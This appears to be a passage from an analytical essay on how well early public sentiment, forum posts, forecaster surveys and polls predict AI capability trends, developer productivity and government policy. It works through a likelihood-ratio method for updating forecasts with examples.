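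Luck also affects the ranking. Three of the top six users have only three or four grades each. Karpathy's ranking method, like that of the film site IMDb, pulls averages based on few grades towards the overall average, but this only reduces the problem. If 30% of all grades were A or better and users differed only by luck, about 27 of every 1,000 users with three grades each would get nothing below an A.

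The exercise is limited evidence of how well people judge AI models. The Hacker News discussions date from December 2015, before chatbots like today's existed, and someone who was right about programming languages may be bad at judging AI. Karpathy's grader also had ten years of hindsight, while a verdict on a model may need to be useful within months.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest ran a better-designed test. Around the start of 2025, it asked people to forecast specific numbers for the end of the year. According to Epoch AI, 421 people answered, mostly followers of the AI Digest's newsletter and X posts. About three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. The respondents were much more interested in AI than most people and expected faster progress.

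Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The last column gives the proportion of those ranges that did contain it.

| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
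| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

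The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Forecasters slightly overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated them on OSWorld. Their largest benchmark error was 20 points, on Cybench. Some had thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high cybersecurity scores because the scores would attract scrutiny.

In the last column, people appear most overconfident about revenue. But everyone forecast the same seven results, so a single surprise could make a hundred people look overconfident. Seven results are too few to measure how well these people judge their own uncertainty in general.

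The FrontierMath forecasts are a rare measurement of whether a launch made people more accurate. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3 and reported a score of about 25%, up from a previous best of 2%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. The announcement cut the error by about two-thirds, though forecasters overreacted slightly. OpenAI's reported score may explain part of the overreaction, since o3's highest score in Epoch AI's own tests was about 18.7%.

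Forecasters did less well on OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three rose. Their average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Many forecasters had doubted that AI could give beginners meaningful help with biological weapons.

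The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey gave forecasters an out-of-date starting point. Its figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, and by December revenue was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to multiply by 3.4. Applying that growth to $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, so the old figure explains roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from forecasters underestimating growth, since revenue multiplied by about 4.8.

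The forecasters overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the eventual figure. Some thought job losses and safety worries would push the share above 5%. Epoch AI suspects that many chose a small round number, but the error also fits a tendency among people who work on a technology to overestimate how much others think about it.

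### Where forecasters were too slow

Forecasters who had to look several years ahead did much worse on AI. In 2022 a tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters to predict events related to AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of its 172 questions that had been settled. Participants gave these probabilities to what AI systems went on to achieve:

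| Achievement | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these were yes-or-no questions, the average Brier score would be about 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% each time. But the questions are closely related, and anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve in general was likely to get all of them wrong, so the four misses are little more evidence than a single miss would be.

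The participants underestimated progress in AI, but not in technology generally. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost between $3.50 and $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as the machines actually did.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a rule that extended the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the rule either. The rule had an advantage because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly or events that were unlikely to happen.

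The Institute's newer panel, LEAP, has also underestimated the pace of progress. In May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of 3.1 hours at 80% success, close to the 3.4 hours that the panel's median expert expected for the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected the 80% time horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037.

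Those dates look late even if progress is no faster than its historical rate. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 hours takes about 1.4 doublings, and METR finds that time horizons at 50% and 80% success follow very similar trends. At the historical rate of one doubling every 210 days, a model would reach 8 hours in February 2027. At the 2025 rate of one every 135 days, it would have reached 8 hours in November 2026. The exact date is uncertain because METR's tasks are now too easy to measure the best models well.

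The experts' two forecasts are also hard to reconcile. A rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December implies a doubling about every seven months. At that rate, a model would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. Reaching eight hours only in 2030 would require progress to slow to a doubling every two and a half years or more. Some panelists may have expected a slowdown, but others may have given a late date because it seemed cautious.

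LEAP's experts also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a $1 million reward each. OpenAI's agents solved one, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. The 60% forecast isn't wrong in itself, but it implied a low chance of a solution so soon. Spread evenly over 15 years, it comes to about 6% a year, which would make a solution by September 2026 about 7% likely. The experts probably thought the later years more likely, which would make their implied chance even lower.

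Even very good forecasters have lagged behind AI progress. Ajeya Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey and later joined METR. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at 50% success would rise from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year, which would take 2.3 doublings. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, covered more than half of those doublings, and Cotra wrote in March that the forecast already seemed much too conservative. Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally, because METR has few very long tasks and has more often had to estimate, rather than measure, how long people take on them.

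Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress. Progress in 2025 ran at about 65% to 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and the AI Digest's respondents predicted higher scores on SWE-bench Verified than models achieved. Moving every forecast date earlier therefore won't reliably make AI forecasts more accurate.

### What developers believed and what METR measured

Programmers can see within minutes whether an AI tool's code works, so they should be among the most reliable judges of whether the tool saves time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this for METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict quality standards.

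Each programmer listed tasks that needed doing and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. There were 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the programmer could use AI on each task. Because the programmers chose the tasks before the toss, AI could not affect the results by changing what counted as a task. When they could use AI, most worked in Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

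Before they began, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer with AI. Experts were even further off, though they had a detailed description of the study. Economists predicted a 39% cut and machine learning researchers a 38% cut.

The researchers reviewed 143 hours of screen recordings and examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence that five contributed and evidence against six. They warned that the result might not apply to other programmers or to later models. The sample was small, and the 95% range for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. An independent reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, assumed that AI's effect varies between studies as much as effects vary across trials in medicine and economics. It estimated a 66%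 to 79% chance that AI slowed programmers down on average, and found that a repeat of the study could have produced either a large speed-up or a large slowdown.

The trial is therefore weak evidence about how much AI slows programmers in general. It is better evidence that programmers can't judge their own speed, because that conclusion depends only on the gap between what participants believed and what researchers measured. That gap was about 39 percentage points, and it would be more than 20 even with the smallest slowdown in the estimated range.

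METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks with newer tools. In February, METR (2026) reported that the original programmers now took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more, so both ranges include no change. But METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the real time savings were probably larger, because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI.

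Some programmers refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks from the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Suppose, for example, that AI saves 5% of the time on 70 tasks and 60% on another 30, and that all 100 take equally long without AI. The true saving is 21.5%, but if programmers hold back the 30, the experiment will find a saving of only 5%.

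METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged more people from taking part. Programmers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited. One programmer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

In the second experiment, programmers seem to have known something about which tasks suit AI, even though they exaggerated the benefit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a speed-up of 6% over all the tasks, but 12% on those that programmers had predicted would go much faster with AI.

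More recent self-reported gains are much larger than any measured effect. According to METR, 349 technical workers surveyed in 2026 gave a median estimate that AI had multiplied the value of their work by between 1.4 and 2. METR doubts that the effect is so large, and the 2025 trial supports that doubt. The workers were also judging value, which can grow more than speed if AI lets them take on different work. For example, a programmer might use AI to write ten small tools that nobody would otherwise have written, producing something new without doing any old task faster.

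On 30 November 2026, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* described a way around the refusals. Everyone in the pilot had AI and worked on speeding up the same program, which adapts an AI model to new data. METR randomly assigned each person to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so it worked about 1.8 times as fast. This is strong evidence that the newer model helped more on that task. It doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI, and other kinds of work may benefit less.

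Faster programming doesn't necessarily produce more software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million records of work at 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully reach software output or employment. After companies adopted agents, reviewing code took longer, and more of the code needed revision. Suppose a change takes four hours to write and two to review. If an agent halves the writing time but review now takes three hours, the total falls only from six hours to five. The programmer could accurately report that coding takes half as long, even though the whole change takes only 17% less time.

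### Which outcomes early verdicts can predict

Early verdicts are most informative when the judges have already seen most of what the outcome depends on. Someone who can't log in or keeps getting wrong answers has useful, direct evidence about the product from the first day. People who follow benchmarks can often forecast next year's scores from the trend. The programmers in METR's trials could see the AI's code, but they never observed how long the task would have taken without it, which they needed to know to tell how much time it had saved.

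Revenue, chip sales and public concern depend on the decisions of millions of people who haven't tried the model yet. The AI Digest's forecasters predicted about half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern, so no standard correction works for enthusiasts' forecasts.

Short-term accuracy is also a poor guide to who is right in the long run. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the settled questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as people who expected them later.

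There have been too few releases to show that launch-week verdicts have general skill, unless that skill is large. Suppose guessing would be right half the time, and we want an 80% chance of detecting real skill with a 5% risk of a false alarm. We would need about 20 independent releases if the verdicts are right 80% of the time, and about 190 if they are right 60% of the time. The Reddit study covered 35 releases over three years, so it could detect the larger skill but not the smaller one.

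## How to use public sentiment in a forecast

Forum sentiment is a noisy measure, fairly accurate for some things and poor for others. A forecaster can use past releases to decide how much weight to give it.

### What forum posts measure

People post about whatever seems worth posting, so a forum is a better guide to how strongly people feel than to how many feel that way. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from Reddit's ChatGPT forum. In the week after GPT-5's release, 27% of posts contained at least one of three complaints: hatred of the new version, anger about losing GPT-4o, or missing conversations. At least 30% of these posts involved emotional support or attachment, although such conversations make up less than 2% of ChatGPT messages by OpenAI's count. Posts about everyday uses such as programming became rarer over the three years,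 probably because those uses were no longer newsworthy or because programmers had moved to specialised forums.

Posts are most reliable on access problems and on whether a product suits its users, because users observe both directly. They are less reliable on switching between products, because complaints don't reliably lead people to leave. Switching is easy, at least for enthusiasts. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed people from technology forums and found that 82% of the 170 with complete answers used two or more AI assistants. But *When the Model Retires* (2026) found that about 7% of the open-source applications it studied, all of which had to replace a withdrawn model, moved to another provider, whether or not their developers had reported that the change broke something.

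The same thing happened on a larger scale in the spring of 2026. Ramp, which handles companies' card and invoice payments, publishes a monthly estimate of how many US businesses pay for AI. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* listed users' growing dissatisfaction with Claude as a threat to Anthropic. But the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose 3.8 points to 34.4% in April and was 43.8% by August, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. The share might have risen faster without the complaints, but a forecast of a fall based on the mood on forums would have been wrong.

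Some researchers assume that people who feel positive about an AI will keep using it. *Like a Therapist, But Not* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI and mental health, counted positive posts as a sign of continued use. Only 700 of its 5,126 posts mentioned continued use directly.

Forum mood is a poor measure of the trend in capability, since complaints about OpenAI's models increased for three years while the models improved. It is an even worse measure of effects on the economy, which depend on several further steps. Even a correct judgment of capability may not predict use. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* called Anthropic's Fable 5 the best model on the market, but a month after its release the model accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, largely because of its price. Use may not predict income either. Forlini (2026) reported that OpenAI's own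 research had found no correlation between AI use and revenue per employee (*OpenAI's 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn't address the biggest question*).

### From the trend to an updated forecast

The procedure below uses an invented model and invented numbers.

A forecast should predict a specific quantity, because "Will the model be good?" has no agreed answer. For example, the forecaster could ask whether the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index three months after release will be on or above the trend line for the leading models of the previous two years. The forecaster should write the question down before reading any reviews, because afterward it is tempting to choose whichever quantity the reviews seem to support.

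**The trend gives a starting probability.** If 14 of the last 20 comparable models were on or above the line fitted to the models before them, the starting probability that the next one will be too is 70%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, even the median forecast did not beat a simple extrapolation, so a forecaster needs a good reason to move far from this number.

Forecasts of a model's capability should separate comments on the model from comments on the product. One way to sort them is to ask whether the company could fix the complaint without retraining the model. Complaints that a higher usage limit, a lower price or a repaired menu would fix are about the product. If a forum has 6,000 posts about a release and 2,000 are clearly about what the model can do, only those 2,000 are relevant to the capability forecast. The others may be useful for a separate forecast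 of subscriptions or refunds.

A release brings newcomers to a forum, and the change in who is posting can look like a change of opinion. Weighting each group by its usual share of posts adjusts for this. Suppose regulars usually write 80% of the posts but wrote only 30% of the 2,000 posted after a release. Of the regulars' posts, 45% are negative, compared with 65% of the newcomers'. The raw negative share is 59%, but with the usual weights it is 49% (0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 65). If the forum's average over the past year was 35%, weighting reduces the apparent rise in negative posts from 24 percentage points to 14.

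When weighting public opinion by group, the choice of groups matters. *The Mythical Swing Voter* (2014) studied a poll of Xbox users during the 2012 US presidential election. Support for Mitt Romney seemed to surge after the first debate, mostly because Democrats were less willing to take the poll for two weeks. Weighting by age, sex and similar characteristics did not remove the false surge, but also weighting by party cut the variation in the poll by more than half. On an AI forum, the equivalent of party is probably which product someone already uses and whether they pay for it.

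**Average over a window.** A single day's posts may reflect one outage or one viral joke, so the forecaster in this example averages the first seven days. The forecaster calls the forum disappointed if the weighted negative share is at least 10 points above its average for the past year. A moving baseline is important because standards rise. Arena voters became harsher towards unchanged models by about 1.7 points a month, and if forum users did the same, almost every model would soon count as a disappointment under a fixed threshold.

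**Update by a likelihood ratio.** The forecaster looks up how the forum reacted to past releases, using the same window and weights. Suppose it was disappointed by 60% of the models that turned out to be below trend and by 40% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5, so disappointment appears one and a half times as often when a model is below trend. The update uses odds:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

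The odds that the model is below trend start at 30 to 70. Multiplying by 1.5 makes them 45 to 70, so the probability that the model is on or above trend is 70/115, or about 61%. If the forum had not been disappointed, the multiplier would have been 40/60 and the probability would have risen to about 78%.

A week of angry posts lowers the forecast only from 70% to 61% because of how often the forum is wrong. The same forum can be much better evidence of an outage. Suppose it fills with complaints about logging in on 90% of days with a serious outage and on 10% of other days. Such complaints are nine times as likely on outage days, so seeing them would raise the estimated probability of an outage from 20% to about 69%.

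**The forecaster should check again at two weeks and three months.** By two weeks the company has usually fixed the model's worst faults, and users have tried it on real work. The forecaster should start again from 70% and apply a likelihood ratio estimated from forum opinion of past models at the same age, because updating the 61% would count much of the same opinion twice. For example, if 60% of below-trend models and 30% of the others still disappoint users after two weeks, continued disappointment would put the forecast at about 54%, and a recovery would put it at about 80%. At three months the index score should be available and will settle the question. The forecaster then adds the release to the record, which improves the ratio for the next one.

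### How uncertain the ratio is

Few releases are available for estimating the ratio. Suppose the figure of 1.5 came from 30 past releases, in which forum users were disappointed by 6 of the 10 below-trend models and 8 of the 20 others. The 95% range for the ratio then runs from about 0.7, which gives an updated probability of 77%, to about 3.1, which gives 43%. With so little data, it is sensible to move the ratio towards 1, for example to 1.3, which would give 64%.

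The list of releases also has to be complete. Estimating the ratio from famous cases such as Llama 4 and GPT-5 will make the forum look more decisive than it is. The forecaster should classify the forum's reaction from posts of the time, without looking at how the model later scored.

Doing the arithmetic helps because people judge weak evidence badly. Augenblick and colleagues gave 500 people signals of 16 strengths and fitted a formula to their responses. By that formula, people treat a likelihood ratio of 1.1 as about 1.16 and a ratio of 5 as only about 3.5, while the error at 1.5 is small. Participants also paid too little attention to how many signals they received, so a forecaster who goes by feel may overrate one vivid post and underrate a long, consistent record.

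### When many posts copy one review

The ratio of 1.5 applies to the forum's verdict as a whole. Forecasters often mistakenly apply it again for every thread or forum that agrees. The table shows how the 70% changes if a forecaster counts several disappointed forums as independent.

| Disappointed forums counted as independent | Probability that the model is on or above trend |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61% |
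| 2 | 51% |
| 3 | 41% |
| 5 | 24% |
| 10 | 4% |

If all ten forums are repeating one early tester's review, the correct answer is still about 61%, and the forecaster who says 4% has become almost certain based on one person's opinion. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) refers to Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it.

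Most real cases fall between full copying and full independence. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that the combined precision of many dependent sources often has a low limit. By the formula for reviewers under an embargo, five forums whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent forums. As a rough rule, the forecaster can raise the ratio to that power, which gives 1.5^1.67, or about 2. The resulting probability is 54%, compared with 24% for five independent forums.

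People often miss such overlap, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) describes models in which it can leave a whole group certain of the wrong answer. The overlap can also be deliberate. *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (2026), a study of an online health forum, found that one account that seemed to be promoting two AI tools had written more than 80% of all mentions of them.

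A forecaster can remove much of the duplication among public posts by counting each account once, grouping posts that link to the same review or repeat its examples, and looking for people who describe a task of their own. Posts from before the first popular review are especially useful because their writers can't have copied it.

Collecting more posts doesn't correct the bias that arises when the people who post aren't representative of all users. Suppose 40% of a model's million users are unhappy, and they are one and a half times as likely to post as the others. About half of the posts will be negative, which overstates the unhappy share by 10 points. A random poll of 24 users typically has an error of about that size, so 10,000 posts would be about as accurate as that poll.

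Election pollsters have measured losses of this size. *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data* (2026) found that a survey was worth only a dozen or two respondents per state, whatever its nominal size. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found that a 2024 poll lost more than 99% of its effective sample size in the biggest states, even though its sample had been matched to the electorate. Weighting alone therefore won't make a forum representative. However, the first study also found that a correction estimated on one presidential election worked for the next, though it tested only one pair of elections. Comparing a forum with its own past average also assumes that its bias stays roughly constant.

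### Combining and revising forecasts

Several forecasters can follow this procedure and pool their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that taking the median in the 2022 tournament improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual forecasters. The gain depends on forecasters making different mistakes. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* describes a benefit of keeping the earliest judges apart, so each forecaster should write down a probability before seeing anyone else's.

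It is less clear whether later discussion helps. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. They found that the effect of social influence depends on how concentrated it is and how the group's first estimates are distributed. A group that mostly listens to one famous reviewer may therefore do better or worse than a group of equals, depending on its first estimates.

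Good forecasters tend to revise often and by small amounts. In *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues found this pattern in more than 400,000 predictions about almost 500 geopolitical questions. The weaker forecasters made rare, large changes or repeated their earlier answers. This doesn't prove that small steps cause accuracy, since people who know a subject well may both follow the news closely and need fewer large corrections. But in an experiment described in Scientific American, about half the forecasters, chosen at random, received an hour of training. They then updated in smaller, more frequent steps and became more accurate, though the training may have improved their accuracy in other ways too.

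### The cost of being slow

A serious objection to discounting public sentiment is that it can delay noticing a real change. In December 2025 programmers reported that coding agents could finish substantial projects, before much of the published evidence showed it. On 10 December, Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025) put the share of businesses paying for AI at 45% in November, unchanged from the month before, and suggested that the effect of recent advances had faded. On 19 December, Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) found adoption roughly on its earlier trend. On 11 February, Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) reported that the share of businesses paying Anthropic had jumped from 16.7% to 19.5% in January. Anyone who ignored the programmers and waited for payments data learned of the change about two months later.

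The procedure doesn't require waiting, because a more informative report has a higher likelihood ratio. Suppose a programmer is three times as likely to report that an agent finished a particular project alone if agents can do such work as if they can't. A forecaster who starts at 20% should move to 43% after one such report, 69% after two independent ones and 95% after four. Four posts that repeat one programmer's story count as one report, so they justify only 43%.

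The December reports had three features that justify a high ratio, all of which are missing from "essentially unusable" and "a game changer." They came from many people working on different code for different employers, so one person's luck or one faulty test couldn't explain them all. They described specific tasks that other programmers could try. They also concerned finished work, which either runs or doesn't. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, so finished work is better evidence than a feeling of speed.

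Even good reports need to be compared with reports about earlier releases. Enthusiasts also praised earlier agents, and people whose agents failed may not have posted. If similar reports had appeared just as often after releases that had no lasting effect, the ratio would be close to 1. The December reports were also evidence about programming, and only weak evidence about other work. A forecaster with a free afternoon can often learn more by giving the agent a familiar task and checking the result than by estimating the ratio.

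Forums can also give early warning of effects that nobody is measuring. Dai and colleagues built a system that checks each day whether a topic has become clearly more common, while limiting the expected share of false alarms. When run on old posts, it detected the growth in emotional attachment to ChatGPT by October 2024. The issue reached wide public attention only in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o. This is the most direct recent test of forum posts as an early signal, and it supports using them. However, the researchers designed the system after they knew what had happened, and they tested only whether it could detect a growing topic, which is easier than predicting how many people will adopt a model or how fast AI will improve.

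## What changing opinion means for policy

Officials learn about new models from many of the same headlines, forums and share prices as everyone else, but they answer to voters, most of whom never post about a model. Representative surveys measure voters' opinions, which have changed much more slowly than those of forum users.

### What representative surveys show

Since December 2022, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) tracks the share who think AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac (2026) asks about harm and good in people's own daily lives, and YouGov (2025) asks whether AI's effects on society will be positive or negative.

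| Pollster | Negative answer | Share giving it |
|---|---|---|
| Pew | More concerned than excited | 38% in December 2022, 52% in mid-2023, 51% in August 2024, 50% in June 2025, 52% in June 2026 |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025, 39% in May 2026 |
| Quinnipiac | More harm than good in daily life | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 |
| YouGov | Negative effects on society | 34% in December 2024, 40% in March 2025, 47% in June 2025, 45% in August 2025 |

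The only large swing in the Pew series came early. The share of people who were concerned rose by 14 points between December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the summer of 2023. The rise averaged 0.4 points a week, though it may have been concentrated in a few weeks. On Reddit, the negative share of posts about DeepSeek rose by 16 points from one 25-day window to the next, or about 4.5 points a week. But the public's swing lasted much longer. The share who were concerned was still 52% three years later, while Reddit users had dropped about two-fifths of their added criticism of OpenAI within months of GPT-5's launch.

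Every Pew reading since mid-2023 has been between 50% and 52%. In that period, DeepSeek R1, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview all appeared, and the share of adults who use chatbots grew from a third in 2024 to about half, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). A yearly survey would still miss a backlash that lasted two months. YouGov asked more often, and its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a survey from 8 to 11 August 2025, which began the day after GPT-5's launch. The negative share was 45%, down from 47% in late June. The margin of error on that change is about 5.5 points, so the launch could have raised the negative share by about three points, but not by the ten points seen on Reddit.

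YouGov recruits volunteers, which makes its results less reliable. For this reason, Roser (2026) left such polls out of *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew found 3% on its randomly recruited panel. The five surveys Roser included all found more negative than positive views of AI.

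Pollsters disagree about the direction of change, partly because they ask different questions. The share of people with a negative view of AI in Gallup's polls fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025 and then rose by 8, a slow reversal. Pew's share hardly moved over the same years, and YouGov's was rising in the first half of 2025. Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did so in 2026, while 37% chose Pew's middle answer. A politician can therefore cite Gallup or Quinnipiac to show that the public is turning against AI, or Pew to show that nothing has changed.

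Overall opinion can also stay flat while groups move in opposite directions. A Pew analysis reposted by prorevnews (2026) found that concern among Republicans fell by 9 points between 2023 and June 2025, while concern among Democrats grew. By June 2026, according to Roser, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited.

Strong opinions about AI don't necessarily decide votes. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in early summer 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The AI Digest's forecasters had also overestimated how many Americans would put AI first.

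### DeepSeek R1 and chip exports

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. On 13 January 2025, a week before DeepSeek released R1, the outgoing Biden administration announced a wider rule that would have limited sales to most of the world. On 27 January, the day Nvidia's shares fell, President Trump said DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" for American industry. Two days later Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that DeepSeek had got around the controls and used Nvidia's chips to build its model.

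People drew opposite lessons from R1. Some argued that export controls on chips had failed, or had pushed Chinese engineers to do more with fewer chips. Others, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that cheaper training made the controls more important, because a company that uses chips more efficiently gains more from each extra chip. R1 couldn't settle the disagreement because nobody could observe what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited chips.

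The government first tightened the controls, requiring a licence in April 2025 for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. According to Nvidia, officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. They did not cite R1. In May the Commerce Department dropped Biden's wider rule. In July the administration allowed H20 sales again, which Lutnick linked to trade talks over rare-earth magnets. In December the administration decided to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200.

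The official view that R1 called for tighter controls outlasted the investors' panic, which had mostly passed by 18 February, but it lasted only about six months. Later evidence did not clearly refute it. Analysts came to doubt that DeepSeek's costs were so low, which weakens the argument that chips had stopped mattering. But in July 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, so there is also less reason to think the controls were keeping Chinese companies far behind. Officials changed the policy for trade reasons, while both arguments were still in dispute.

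### GPT-5 and the claim that AGI was not near

On 9 August 2025, two days after GPT-5's launch, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that the leading models were clustering around similar scores, contrary to predictions of a rapid take-off in which one company's model would improve itself and leave the others behind. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was now "effectively proven wrong".

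No formal act followed directly from these statements. In December Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an order against state AI laws, but its stated reason was that companies would struggle to comply with fifty sets of rules. The belief that AGI is distant makes it easier to justify both that order and the sale of H200 chips, so GPT-5's reception may have helped indirectly, though nothing in the order's reasoning shows that it did.

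Sacks was right about the clustering, since leads at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index had become short and several companies stayed close together. Krishnan's claim was much weaker, because GPT-5 had kept to the existing trend, and by November 2026 several well-known forecasters thought AGI might well arrive before 2028. Those forecasters may be wrong too, but the timing of AGI was clearly still an open question.

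The official view changed more slowly than the opinions that had produced it. Reddit users had partly calmed down by November 2025, and many experts had moved their forecasts to earlier dates by February, but the administration did not visibly change course until the spring. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes that change.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the government's response

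The third case, described in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026), moved faster. At the end of March 2026, Fortune revealed that Anthropic was developing a powerful new family of models called Mythos. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but withheld it from the public because, in its own tests, the model had found security weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. Instead, Anthropic gave access to a group of trusted organisations, which grew from 20 to 150, so they could repair their systems first.

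Senior officials, including the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Amodei in April (Claims Journal, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). By early May the administration was reconsidering its opposition to safety reviews (Axios, *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026). On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that future models should be released only after being proven safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026).

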